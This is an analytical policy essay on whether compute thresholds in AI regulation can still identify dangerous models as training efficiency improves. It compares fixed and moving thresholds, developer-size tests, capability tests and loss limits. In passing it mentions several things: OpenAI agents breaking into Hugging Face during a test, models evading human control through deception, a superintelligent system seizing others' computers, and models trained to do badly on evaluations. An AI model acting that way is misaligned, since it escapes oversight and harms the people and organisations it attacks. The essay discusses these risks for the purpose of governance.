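Larger models have since scored far higher. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model scored 97.5% on the benchmark's first version. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), which builds on the tiny model, gives the original's score as 44.6%. Within nine months of the tiny model's publication, a general model had more than doubled its score on the kind of puzzle the smaller model was built for.

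The tiny model also can't read a manual, write software or plan an attack. It turns one grid into another, and its training data consist of puzzles with known answers, so it is weak evidence that small models could be dangerous in general. But some dangerous tasks also have a fixed kind of input and an answer that someone can check. Predicting the effect of a mutation is closer to this kind of task than breaking into a company network is.

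### How much computation a brain uses

The human brain is the best evidence that general intelligence might need less compute than today's models use. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to do what a brain does. He mainly estimated the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. He also scaled up from the compute that artificial systems need to imitate parts of the brain, and used the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit.

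Carlsmith finds estimates between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second plausible for matching the human brain's performance on tasks. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, which is roughly the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. He gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

Thirty years contain about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds. Multiplying the estimates by this number gives the computation in 30 years of a human life:

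| FLOP per second | FLOP over 30 years | Compared with the legal thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | about 10^22 | a thousandth of the European threshold |
| 10^15 | about 10^24 | a tenth of the European threshold |
| 10^17 | about 9.5 × 10^25 | above the European threshold, just below California's |
| 10^21 | about 10^30 | far above both |

At the central estimate, a person takes less than half as much compute to become an adult expert as Evo 2 took to train, which is well below every general-purpose compute threshold now in law. According to a comment on Steven Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 1*, a human lifetime takes roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, an amount of compute that cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later.

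The table does not forecast when anyone will train such a system, because Carlsmith's estimates assume that somebody already has the right software, which may be very hard to create. The estimates are also for running a system with human abilities, and training one usually takes far more compute. One image classifier needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train. Treating a lifetime as a training run assumes a learning method as good as the brain's, which nobody has.

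Existing models show how much the learning method matters. By the central estimate, training GPT-4 took about 20 times the compute a human brain uses in a lifetime, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times. Both can recall far more facts than any person, but neither could learn a new job the way a person does. Carlsmith also warns that a computer would need enough memory and fast enough connections between its parts to match the brain, and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the numbers.

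Another objection is that people learn new skills quickly only because they have already learned so much. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has had a "roughly two decade-long pretraining run". This is a good objection to comparing those 30 hours with a self-driving car company's enormous driving data, but it doesn't affect the estimate of 10^24 FLOP, which already includes the two decades.

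### Byrnes's scenario

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) builds a scenario on the brain argument. ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden rise in an AI system's abilities.) Byrnes studies the brain to prepare for AI that works like it. He thinks large language models will never become superintelligent, by which he means much better and faster than people at figuring things out in almost every field. In his view, the models' power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, so it is unclear how they could go far beyond what people already know.

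Byrnes expects another kind of AI to go further, because the brain shows that a simpler and more powerful learning method exists. The brain's design has to fit in the fairly small human genome, and the same design allowed people to invent farming, science and computers. Once researchers understand the main idea, he thinks they could use 100,000 existing neuroscience papers to fill in the details.

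He guesses that a system with human-level ability would need about one gaming graphics card, even to train from scratch. Training would take at least a thousand times less compute than the language models of 2022 did. GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his guess implies about 2 × 10^22, a five-hundredth of the European threshold. At the optimistic chip price, the run would cost about $14,000. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish within a couple of weeks.

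Byrnes also expects little warning. Few people would notice a new method until it could do something that language models can't. From that point, he thinks superintelligence might take zero to 30 person-years of further research, and zero to two years of calendar time. He compares it with AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled human is hard, but going well beyond that takes little extra work. Training would be cheap enough for tens of thousands of groups to afford the final version. Developers would also not need to sell an early version to pay for a bigger one, so the public might never see the weaker versions.

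Byrnes thinks this method will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says that nobody really knows. He does not defend the compute estimate in the essay, and one commenter objects that the most controversial claims rest only on his intuition. Another commenter notes that several alternatives to the Transformer perform about as well but not much better, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. A third replies that the whole approach may have that bottleneck, in which case a different approach could escape it.

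In the most detailed reply, the first comment on the essay, the commenter argues that a weak and inefficient version of the new method would come before the efficient one. Developers could combine that version with language models and run it on far more chips. The commenter expects that someone with a much bigger cluster would train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Even AlphaZero's rise was not that abrupt, as the commenter estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times more compute.

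Whether the early version would exceed the legal thresholds depends on how much compute a mature one needs. The commenter imagines a first system that needs a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime. If a lifetime takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, that system needs 3 × 10^26, which is above both thresholds. If the mature method needs only Byrnes's 2 × 10^22, a version a thousand times less efficient needs 2 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold but below California's. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, even the system that first took 3 × 10^26 would need less than California's threshold in about six months and less than Europe's in about a year and a half.

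### Models that keep learning after release

A method modelled on the brain would cause another problem for compute thresholds, because brains keep learning on the job, while language models mostly stop learning once they are put to work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that this is language models' main weakness. AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet, while a person can pick up unfamiliar software at work. He gives the example of a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a certain kind of cell. A developer could easily train a model to do that, but it would not be worth repeating the training for every laboratory's way of preparing slides and every other small task in the job.

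Patel expects significant progress on this problem, known as continual learning, by 2030. Copies of an AI system could then merge what they have learned, which people cannot do.

A model that keeps learning after release has no final training total. Suppose a developer trains a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold, and releases it. A hundred thousand copies then each learn from a million tokens a day. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, together they use 3 × 10^22 FLOP a day for learning. If the developer merges what they learn into one model, its total passes the threshold of 10^25 after about five and a half months. If the copies stay separate, each adds only about 10^20 FLOP in a year, and none comes close to the threshold. The copies use the same amount of computation in both cases, but the merged model has learned from a hundred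 thousand times as much experience after release as any single copy.

The EU's AI Act may not count computation used for learning during deployment. Heim and Koessler quote one of its recitals (explanatory passages that introduce the rules), which counts computation meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". Officials could decide to count later learning too, but they would need a running total from the developer, and nobody would have one for an open-weight model.

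Testing would also become less reliable. Byrnes points out that a system may not understand something when officials test it, then work it out later. A model that fails a hacking test in March might pass it in June after three months of security work for customers, with no new training run to prompt another test.

Continual learning could favour large developers. A company with millions of users could collect more experience than anyone else and merge it into one model, so its system might well be the most capable. But its lead would come from the number of copies of the model in use, which depends on inference compute and customers. A threshold based on the original training run would not measure either.

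### What it takes to discover a better method

Much depends on who finds a new method first. If discovery takes a great deal of compute, that will probably be the largest developers. AI systems may also do more of the discovering. In his essay for OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki compares research on training methods with mathematics, where the company's models suddenly began to resolve long-open problems. He concedes that deep learning relies more on experiments. But researchers in the field have often missed simple insights for years, so he thinks AI could conceivably produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

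Pachocki credits automation with only a smaller part of the steep fall in the loss of OpenAI's models in 2026, though he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest ones. Patel finds it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. Pachocki's report weakens that objection a little, but it concerns better pretraining, and Patel was writing about learning from experience.

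The cost of testing ideas limits both human and automated researchers. Testing a new training method requires training models with it, whereas a mathematician can check a proof by reading it. Suppose an AI system suggests 1,000 ideas, of which only one is a real advance. If a run of 10^21 FLOP is enough to judge each idea, testing them all takes 10^24 FLOP, or about $700,000 at the optimistic chip price, which a start-up could afford. If each test takes 10^24 FLOP, the total is about $700 million, which only a few companies could afford.

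For language models, the evidence suggests that small experiments miss much of what a new method gains at larger scale. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes from work by Gundlach and colleagues that most past progress came from changes whose benefits grew with compute. If so, researchers could have seen in small experiments that the Transformer beat the LSTM, but not how large its advantage would become. Forethought takes this pattern as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic research would not work unless governments also limited compute.

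By contrast, the start-up Magic claims a fifty-fold saving. Jolicoeur-Martineau also developed the Tiny Recursive Model by experimenting with networks of a few million parameters, although nobody has shown that her method works for general tasks.

Byrnes argues that the history of language models is a poor guide here. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* he disputes the common view that their efficiency comes from a long series of improvements. To the extent that view is true, he thinks it is because language models rely on huge amounts of data and compute, which a method modelled on the brain would not. He may be right, but his claim can't be tested until such a method exists.

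If AI systems do make the discoveries, the leading companies have an advantage at first, because they can use their best models before releasing them and have the chips to test many ideas. The fixed-line claim could still fail, because a company that found a way to train a dangerous model with 10^24 FLOP would have no technical reason to use more until it wanted a better one. Its first such model would be below both thresholds.

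### Whether the largest developers would gain most

Defenders of the relative claim can accept that a far more efficient method may exist and still make the reinvestment argument, that the largest developers would adopt the method quickly and run it with thousands of times more compute than anyone else. But this argument is much harder to defend for a sudden jump than for gradual progress.

This argument assumes that the leading developers learn of the new method. They will if one of them discovers it or if the inventor publishes it. Byrnes thinks brain-like AI will come through small experiments that researchers post openly online, which gives the leaders a chance to notice. But he also expects the method to look unimportant until shortly before it becomes dangerous, so access to the paper may not be enough. Google's researchers published the Transformer in 2017, but OpenAI, then a much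 smaller organisation, turned it into GPT-3 and ChatGPT. A group that understood what it had found could also keep it secret, and would be hard to detect if it used only ten rented chips.

Once the leaders know about the method, hardware would hardly slow them down. A run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP would occupy ten H100s for about a month at 70% of their peak speed, the rate that the $14,000 estimate implies. A cluster of 100,000 could finish it in about five minutes if developers could divide the work that finely. Most of the delay would come from understanding the method and rewriting software built for language models. Suppose that takes six months. If the inventors need two years to get from their first impressive result to a dangerous system, a leader that starts right after that result has plenty of time to overtake them. If they need only three months, the first dangerous system comes from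 a tiny training run, and the relative claim is false at that point.

The defence also depends on how capable a system has to be before it is dangerous. Suppose the leader uses the new method with 10^27 FLOP and a small group uses it with 2 × 10^22. The leader's system is presumably far more capable, so the relative claim holds. But if 10^22 is enough for a system that can cause a catastrophe, the small group's system can cause one too. A threshold low enough to include it would cover training runs that cost about $7,000. The harm claim would also be doubtful, since the world might have only weeks to prepare between the leader's system and the copies.

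Some dangers would still depend on large amounts of hardware. By Carlsmith's central estimate, one copy of a system that matches a human brain needs about as much computation per second as one H100 provides. Renting a thousand H100s at an optimistic $1.80 an hour each would cost $1,800 an hour, which a criminal group could afford for a few days. A million copies would need a million chips, which very few organisations control. Byrnes doubts that this limit would hold back a superintelligent system for long, because it could break into other people's computers and use their chips. For systems closer to human ability, the number of copies would still matter a great deal, and governments could learn more about it from the owners of data centres than from the size of any training run.

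## How a first filter can be designed if the link weakens

If dangerous models can appear below a compute threshold, legislators can lower the threshold, tie it to the size of the largest training run, or select models by some other test. Each option misses different models and burdens different developers. The filter can include many harmless models if their developers only have to send a notification, but it has to be narrower if each developer must pay for regular outside evaluations.

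### Anthropic's threshold and its size tests

Anthropic's draft federal bill combines a threshold of 10^25 FLOP with fairly heavy duties. Developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Registered outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and its models. The department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

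Sacks argues that the bill would favor established companies because fixed costs like these weigh more on small ones. He would be right if a compute threshold were the only condition, since a run of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's optimistic chip price. But under the framework behind the bill, which Anthropic published in June 2026, a developer of very large models is covered only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. At the same chip price, $1 billion would pay for about 140 runs of 10^25 FLOP.

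If the final bill keeps these tests, they answer most of Sacks's objection, which, as EconoTimes reports it, concerns only the threshold. But the research test could still catch a start-up that has raised a lot of money and earned little. Baker Botts also expects the rules to shape future contracts and compliance expectations, so an exempt company might have to meet some of them anyway to keep its customers. The bill is an early, private draft, so its scope may change.

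The size tests also exempt some developers that a lower threshold might otherwise cover. In the hospital example, a small firm used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to match a dangerous skill that the leader had reached two years earlier. Its training run exceeds Anthropic's threshold, but the firm would have no duties if it was small enough. The lower threshold would be more useful for large developers, because it could cover efficient models like those that Anthropic says advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP.

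Without the size tests, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would still be too high to cover most of the leading open-weight models whose compute is known. DeepSeek V4 Flash took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A threshold low enough to include it would apply to any run that cost more than about $1.7 million. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, each further tenfold cut in the threshold would offset only one year of that decline.

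### California's two reviews

In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations that Governor Newsom had requested two months earlier. The agency consulted four outside experts. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that the recommendations would expand disclosure rules to include loss-of-control cases such as the attack on Hugging Face. Lowering the compute threshold would not have the same effect, because a law can cover a company and its model without requiring the company to report this kind of event.

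Several other recommendations concern the company more than any one model. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists a requirement that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. Officials would then learn about research that a training total leaves out. Developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency, and the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

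Accounts differ on who would have to follow California's recommended safety standards. The governor's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the standards would apply to major developers of advanced models. A first filter would be unnecessary if the standards covered all AI companies, but every start-up would then have to pay for independent testing. Limiting them to major developers would require a definition of "major". The recommendations would become binding only if legislators passed them into law.

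In a separate review of the threshold, the California Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training whether the law will apply to it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result. These criteria favor compute over capability tests, because a developer plans its compute in advance and a cloud company can confirm the figure.

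The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the purposes of California's act. If Congress adopted 10^25, the department would have a good reason to recommend the same number. (Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting, which would make California's threshold matter less.)

However, the department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The threshold therefore stays at 10^26 until the legislature passes another law. The department had not yet submitted its first report in August 2026, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Even some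 supporters of the law's narrow scope want a better definition of a frontier model, as Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* shows.

An agency can usually change a compute threshold faster than a legislature can. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that regulations carry a legal risk, because courts can strike them down on some grounds that don't apply to statutes. It describes a compromise in which the legislature writes a broad definition and an agency fills in the technical details and updates them. The revoked US executive order had this structure, with 10^26 operations as a placeholder until the Department of Commerce set its own conditions. The European Commission can also amend its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

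### A line that moves with the largest run

A law could cover every model trained with at least a certain fraction, such as a tenth, of the compute of the largest run so far. It would then not need constant amendment, and small developers would not gradually come under it. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that advances in computing and continued investment could push more models over a fixed threshold. For example, if every developer's runs grew fivefold a year, a developer whose largest run today is 4 × 10^23 FLOP would reach a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP in two years. At the optimistic chip price, a run of 4 × 10^23 FLOP costs about $280,000.

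But a moving threshold stops covering an existing danger sooner. Suppose a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the largest run so far, is the first with some dangerous capability, and the law covers everything above a tenth of that. Each year the threshold rises fivefold with the largest run, while better methods cut the compute needed for the capability to a third. The capability therefore drops 15-fold relative to the threshold each year:

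years until the capability fits under the line = ln(10) / ln(5 × 3) = 0.85

The table compares this with fixed thresholds, for two rates of efficiency gain.

| Threshold, with the largest run at 10^27 FLOP | Years covered at 3x a year | Years covered at 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^26 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Fixed at 10^25 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| A hundredth of the largest run | 1.7 | 1.2 |

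A moving threshold therefore relies heavily on the harm claim. Such a threshold makes sense if defenders can deal with a new capability in about ten months, which a browser maker might manage but a public health system could not.

The threshold would also depend on a number that developers keep secret. One wasteful run, as Grok 4's may have been, could raise the threshold enough to let more efficient competitors escape scrutiny. A developer planning a run would not know what the threshold would be when the run finished, though an agency could solve that problem by announcing the threshold once a year.

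In his 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that neither a rising nor a fixed compute threshold would work for long. If regulators kept raising the threshold, he expected it to apply only to the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reached the same capabilities with less compute. If regulators left it alone, he expected it to eventually cover much of the industry. He saw little value in rules that covered only the largest companies, because those companies already took safety seriously and tested their models.

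That last point has held up poorly. OpenAI was testing its models in July 2026, but its agents broke into Hugging Face during one of those tests. Regulators therefore have reason to examine even the companies that take safety most seriously. Ball's point about smaller companies has held up much better, given the open-weight models.

Ball also argues that thresholds give developers a reason to use less compute. Banking law imposes stricter rules on banks with more capital, but most companies want to grow anyway. Compute, by contrast, is a cost that developers already want to cut. The incentive is weaker for developers further above the threshold. A developer that planned to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could stay below 10^25 by giving up about two months of progress, if training methods become three times as efficient each year. One that planned to use 10^26 would give up about two years. Developers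 near the threshold will therefore be tempted to stay below it, but most of the leading ones won't be.

In Transformer's defence of thresholds, from the same year, regulators would raise a threshold only if tests of the models above it found nothing dangerous. By that standard they should not raise it now, because developers have reported dangerous capabilities in several recent models, including GPT-6 Astra. Transformer leaves open whether thresholds should fall once dangerous capabilities spread to smaller models, which is now the harder question.

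### Rules aimed at developers

Another option is to regulate the company instead of the model. In 2025 Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for aiming rules at developers, which fits Ball's earlier point that companies don't usually try to become smaller. Several proposals now partly take this approach. A proposed California ballot measure would create a commission to oversee "frontier AI companies", which it defines partly by their scale (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). In Congress, Representatives Trahan and Obernolte have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which builds on the California and New York laws. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the act's full licensing scheme applies only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending.

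Regulating the company avoids many of the problems with counting compute. Officials would not need to decide how much of a reward model's or a teacher model's compute to count toward another model's total. They could look at all the company's important models, including those it uses only internally and those it improves in stages after release. They could also examine security and monitoring, which failed in the Hugging Face attack.

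California's revenue test exempts well-funded companies with few sales from the law's heavier duties, and Anthropic's research-spending test would close most of that gap. A run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $700 million even at the optimistic chip price, and a company that can afford one will probably spend at least another $300 million on experiments and researchers. Auditors could check a company's total spending, though companies might argue about what counts as AI research.

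A rule based on company size alone would also cover some companies that are no threat. A carmaker could spend more than $1 billion a year on software for self-driving cars without training any general-purpose model. Anthropic's framework avoids this by covering only companies that also have a very large model. The more serious problem is that all size tests exempt small companies that follow the leaders. A start-up could publish a distilled model that is good at hacking, and a developer-based rule would not cover the start-up until it grew.

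Developer-based rules therefore depend on a version of the relative claim, that new dangers appear first at the largest companies. This is easier to defend than the claim about the largest training runs, because a large company can be first with an efficient model, as Anthropic apparently was in 2026, or with one that owes its skills mainly to reinforcement learning. The claim about companies would still fail if a small group discovered a learning method that needs much less compute, as Steven Byrnes expects, and kept it secret.

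### Testing for the capability itself

Since regulators care about what a model can do, a law could cover models based on their abilities. The revoked executive order's broad definition did this by covering models that performed very well, or that someone could easily modify to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security or public health. Its examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception.

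California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, shows why it matters whether lawmakers join two tests with "or" or "and". The version that the state senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute that one could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a model trained with that much in 2024. Because of the "or", the second test would have kept covering dangerous models that fell below 10^26 operations as methods improved. If methods became three times as efficient each year, it would have applied to a model trained with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations in 2026.

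The final version dropped that test and required a model to exceed 10^26 operations and to cost more than $100 million. This protected small developers as compute got cheaper, but it made the problem of efficient models worse. Suppose $100 million buys exactly 10^26 operations at the start and hardware becomes 1.4 times cheaper each year. After five years, the same sum buys about 5.4 × 10^26. If training methods also become three times as efficient each year, a developer could spend $100 million on a model that would have required more than 1,300 times the threshold with the original methods, and still be exempt.

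But the May version would have been hard to apply, because in 2024 developers had no public model to compare theirs with. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, probably the first released models trained with more than 10^26 operations, came out in February 2025. A set score on an agreed test would be clearer, but developers could train their models to do badly on it. Keeping the questions secret would make that harder, but developers then wouldn't know whether the law applied to them until officials had tested their models. With any capability test, officials would also get no warning about a model before it was trained.

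Transformer objects most strongly to the cost of going without a compute threshold, arguing that every new model would then need expensive tests, which would be a "death knell for many startups". It also rejects other measures, such as the number of users, because many of them become known only after release. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* reports that in 2025 an expert group recommended combining benchmark results, the number of commercial users and the level of risk. A count of users would help decide which released models to examine first, but it comes too late for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

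A quick automated evaluation would cost little compared with training, although the objection about cost holds for a full evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. If every attempt cost $12.50, which is what it cost Claude Opus 4.5 to solve one of the easier tasks, a full set would cost about $4,400. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's cost of $0.28, it would be about $100. Even $4,400 is less than 1% of the roughly $700,000 that a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs at the optimistic price. Building the tests and hiring people to interpret the results would add to the cost, but a government could pay for both once and let developers share them.

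The next table shows the results of applying five possible filters to some invented models, assuming that the capability test works and the developers don't cheat. "Large" means that a developer meets Anthropic's size tests, and the developer-based rule covers every general-purpose model from a large developer.

| Model | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25 | Above 10^25, large developers only | Developer-based rule | Capability test |
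|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer's biggest model, 10^27 FLOP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Large developer's efficient frontier model, 5 × 10^25 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Start-up's dangerous follower, 3 × 10^25 | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Start-up's dangerous distilled model, 5 × 10^24 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Start-up's harmless model, 2 × 10^25 | no | yes | no | no | no |

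The capability test looks best here, but the table leaves out the work of testing all five models. The test also gives no advance warning. The most promising design would probably combine it with two other filters. Large developers would have continuing duties as companies, whatever the size of their latest training run. Smaller developers would have to run a cheap automated test before releasing a general-purpose model above a low compute threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, and only models that did well on it would need a full evaluation.

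Under this design, the low threshold would determine only who spends a few thousand dollars on a test, so setting it too low would do little harm. It would cover the distilled model in the table, but it would still miss a biological design tool, which needs its own rules, and a model from anyone who ignored the law. Transformer argued that few companies would secretly train a frontier model because they would be spending hundreds of millions of dollars on something they could get caught doing, but that is much less reassuring when the run costs $700,000.

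### Limits on pretraining loss

In his essay for OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki proposes measuring progress by pretraining loss instead of compute. He wants leading developers to agree on a shared industry standard that would set a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and state what they must achieve before passing it. One possible condition is a new way to monitor what models are doing that would replace today's practice of reading their written reasoning. He also wants developers to agree on how to test models with a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, where he expects further transformative abilities to appear.

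Developers might reach that range soon. OpenAI has reported a model at about 0.76, and its loss fell by about 0.156 a year in 2026. At that rate, getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months. That rate may not last, but an agreement that took a year to negotiate could easily come too late.

Loss has a clear advantage over compute as a first filter. If a developer finds a way to pretrain an equally good model with a fiftieth of the compute, as Magic claims to have done, the model's compute total falls but its loss does not get worse. Outsiders can also measure an open-weight model's loss themselves, but they usually have to rely on the developer for its compute total.

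Pachocki concedes that loss has several problems as a measure. Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their losses are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. Progress may look smaller than it is as loss approaches its unknown floor, and loss does not reflect improvements made outside pretraining, including long reasoning.

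Later training is the most damaging omission for a safety limit. Kaplan's comparison of the Claude Sonnet models showed that capability can rise while loss barely changes. A developer could therefore stop just short of an agreed limit and keep making its model more dangerous through reinforcement learning. Pachocki doesn't specify the "other measurements" that would have to detect this.

Choosing the test data would also be difficult. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, which it can't publish without letting everyone train on it. Companies can share such data privately, as OpenAI did with Microsoft, but a regulator would probably need a neutral organisation to hold it. The regulator would have to choose a subject too. Magic's claimed saving was several times larger on computer science papers than on mathematics papers, so a specialised developer could be over a limit on one subject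 and under it on another. Pachocki notes that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

For now, loss seems more useful as an extra figure for large developers to report than as a test of which developers to regulate. If a developer's loss fell unexpectedly without a rise in compute, officials would know that the developer had found much better methods and that they should reconsider the compute threshold.

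### Whether efficiency gains eventually defeat any compute line

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examines a much stricter use of compute. Governments would ban training above a threshold, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and check that nobody used them for forbidden runs. Barnett argues that such a ban works only if training advanced models requires large, monitored clusters and every model developers can train below the threshold is safe.

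Continued efficiency gains undermine both conditions. Governments can respond at first by lowering the threshold. But as the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, a cluster too small to monitor eventually becomes enough to train one. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible by the time a single consumer graphics card could train such a model.

The time until a single chip can train a dangerous model depends on how fast the compute needed falls. One H100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year at 40% of its peak speed. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. If that requirement falls threefold each year, one H100 could complete the training within a year in about eight years' time. If it falls tenfold each year, the wait is a little under four years. At 2.2x a year, the rate Epoch AI derives for small runs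 from the work of Gundlach and colleagues, the wait is more than 11 years. Governments would lose control sooner, because they would also struggle to track a hundred chips.

The argument also assumes that the danger does not fade. If defenders learn to cope with a capability, governments can let it spread and control only more advanced ones. But Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build a model that would, or be modified to do either. By this definition, better software security would not make a model safe if it can speed up AI research.

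Governments could try to slow the efficiency gains by restricting research. Barnett thinks they would need some such restrictions to hold back AI progress for more than a few months. He notes that relatively few people can advance the frontier, so other governments might notice if one country recruited them for a secret project. But restrictions on human researchers would not stop a small group from finding a better method by chance, and they would matter much less once AI systems could do the research. Other advances, such as methods for training one model across many small clusters, could help people get around the ban. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters to make that harder.

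A ban would fail even sooner if someone trained and released a dangerous model. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Governments would therefore have to monitor far smaller clusters after a release. Even if the developer deleted its own copy, it could not prove to other countries that no others existed.

A first filter can tolerate more failure than a ban. If a dangerous model falls below a reporting threshold, officials lose a chance to examine it, but they can still learn about its capabilities from larger models that developers trained earlier. They can also lower the threshold or add a capability test without an international agreement. But Barnett classes gains in training efficiency as almost impossible to reverse, because once researchers publish a better training method, anyone with enough chips can use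 it.
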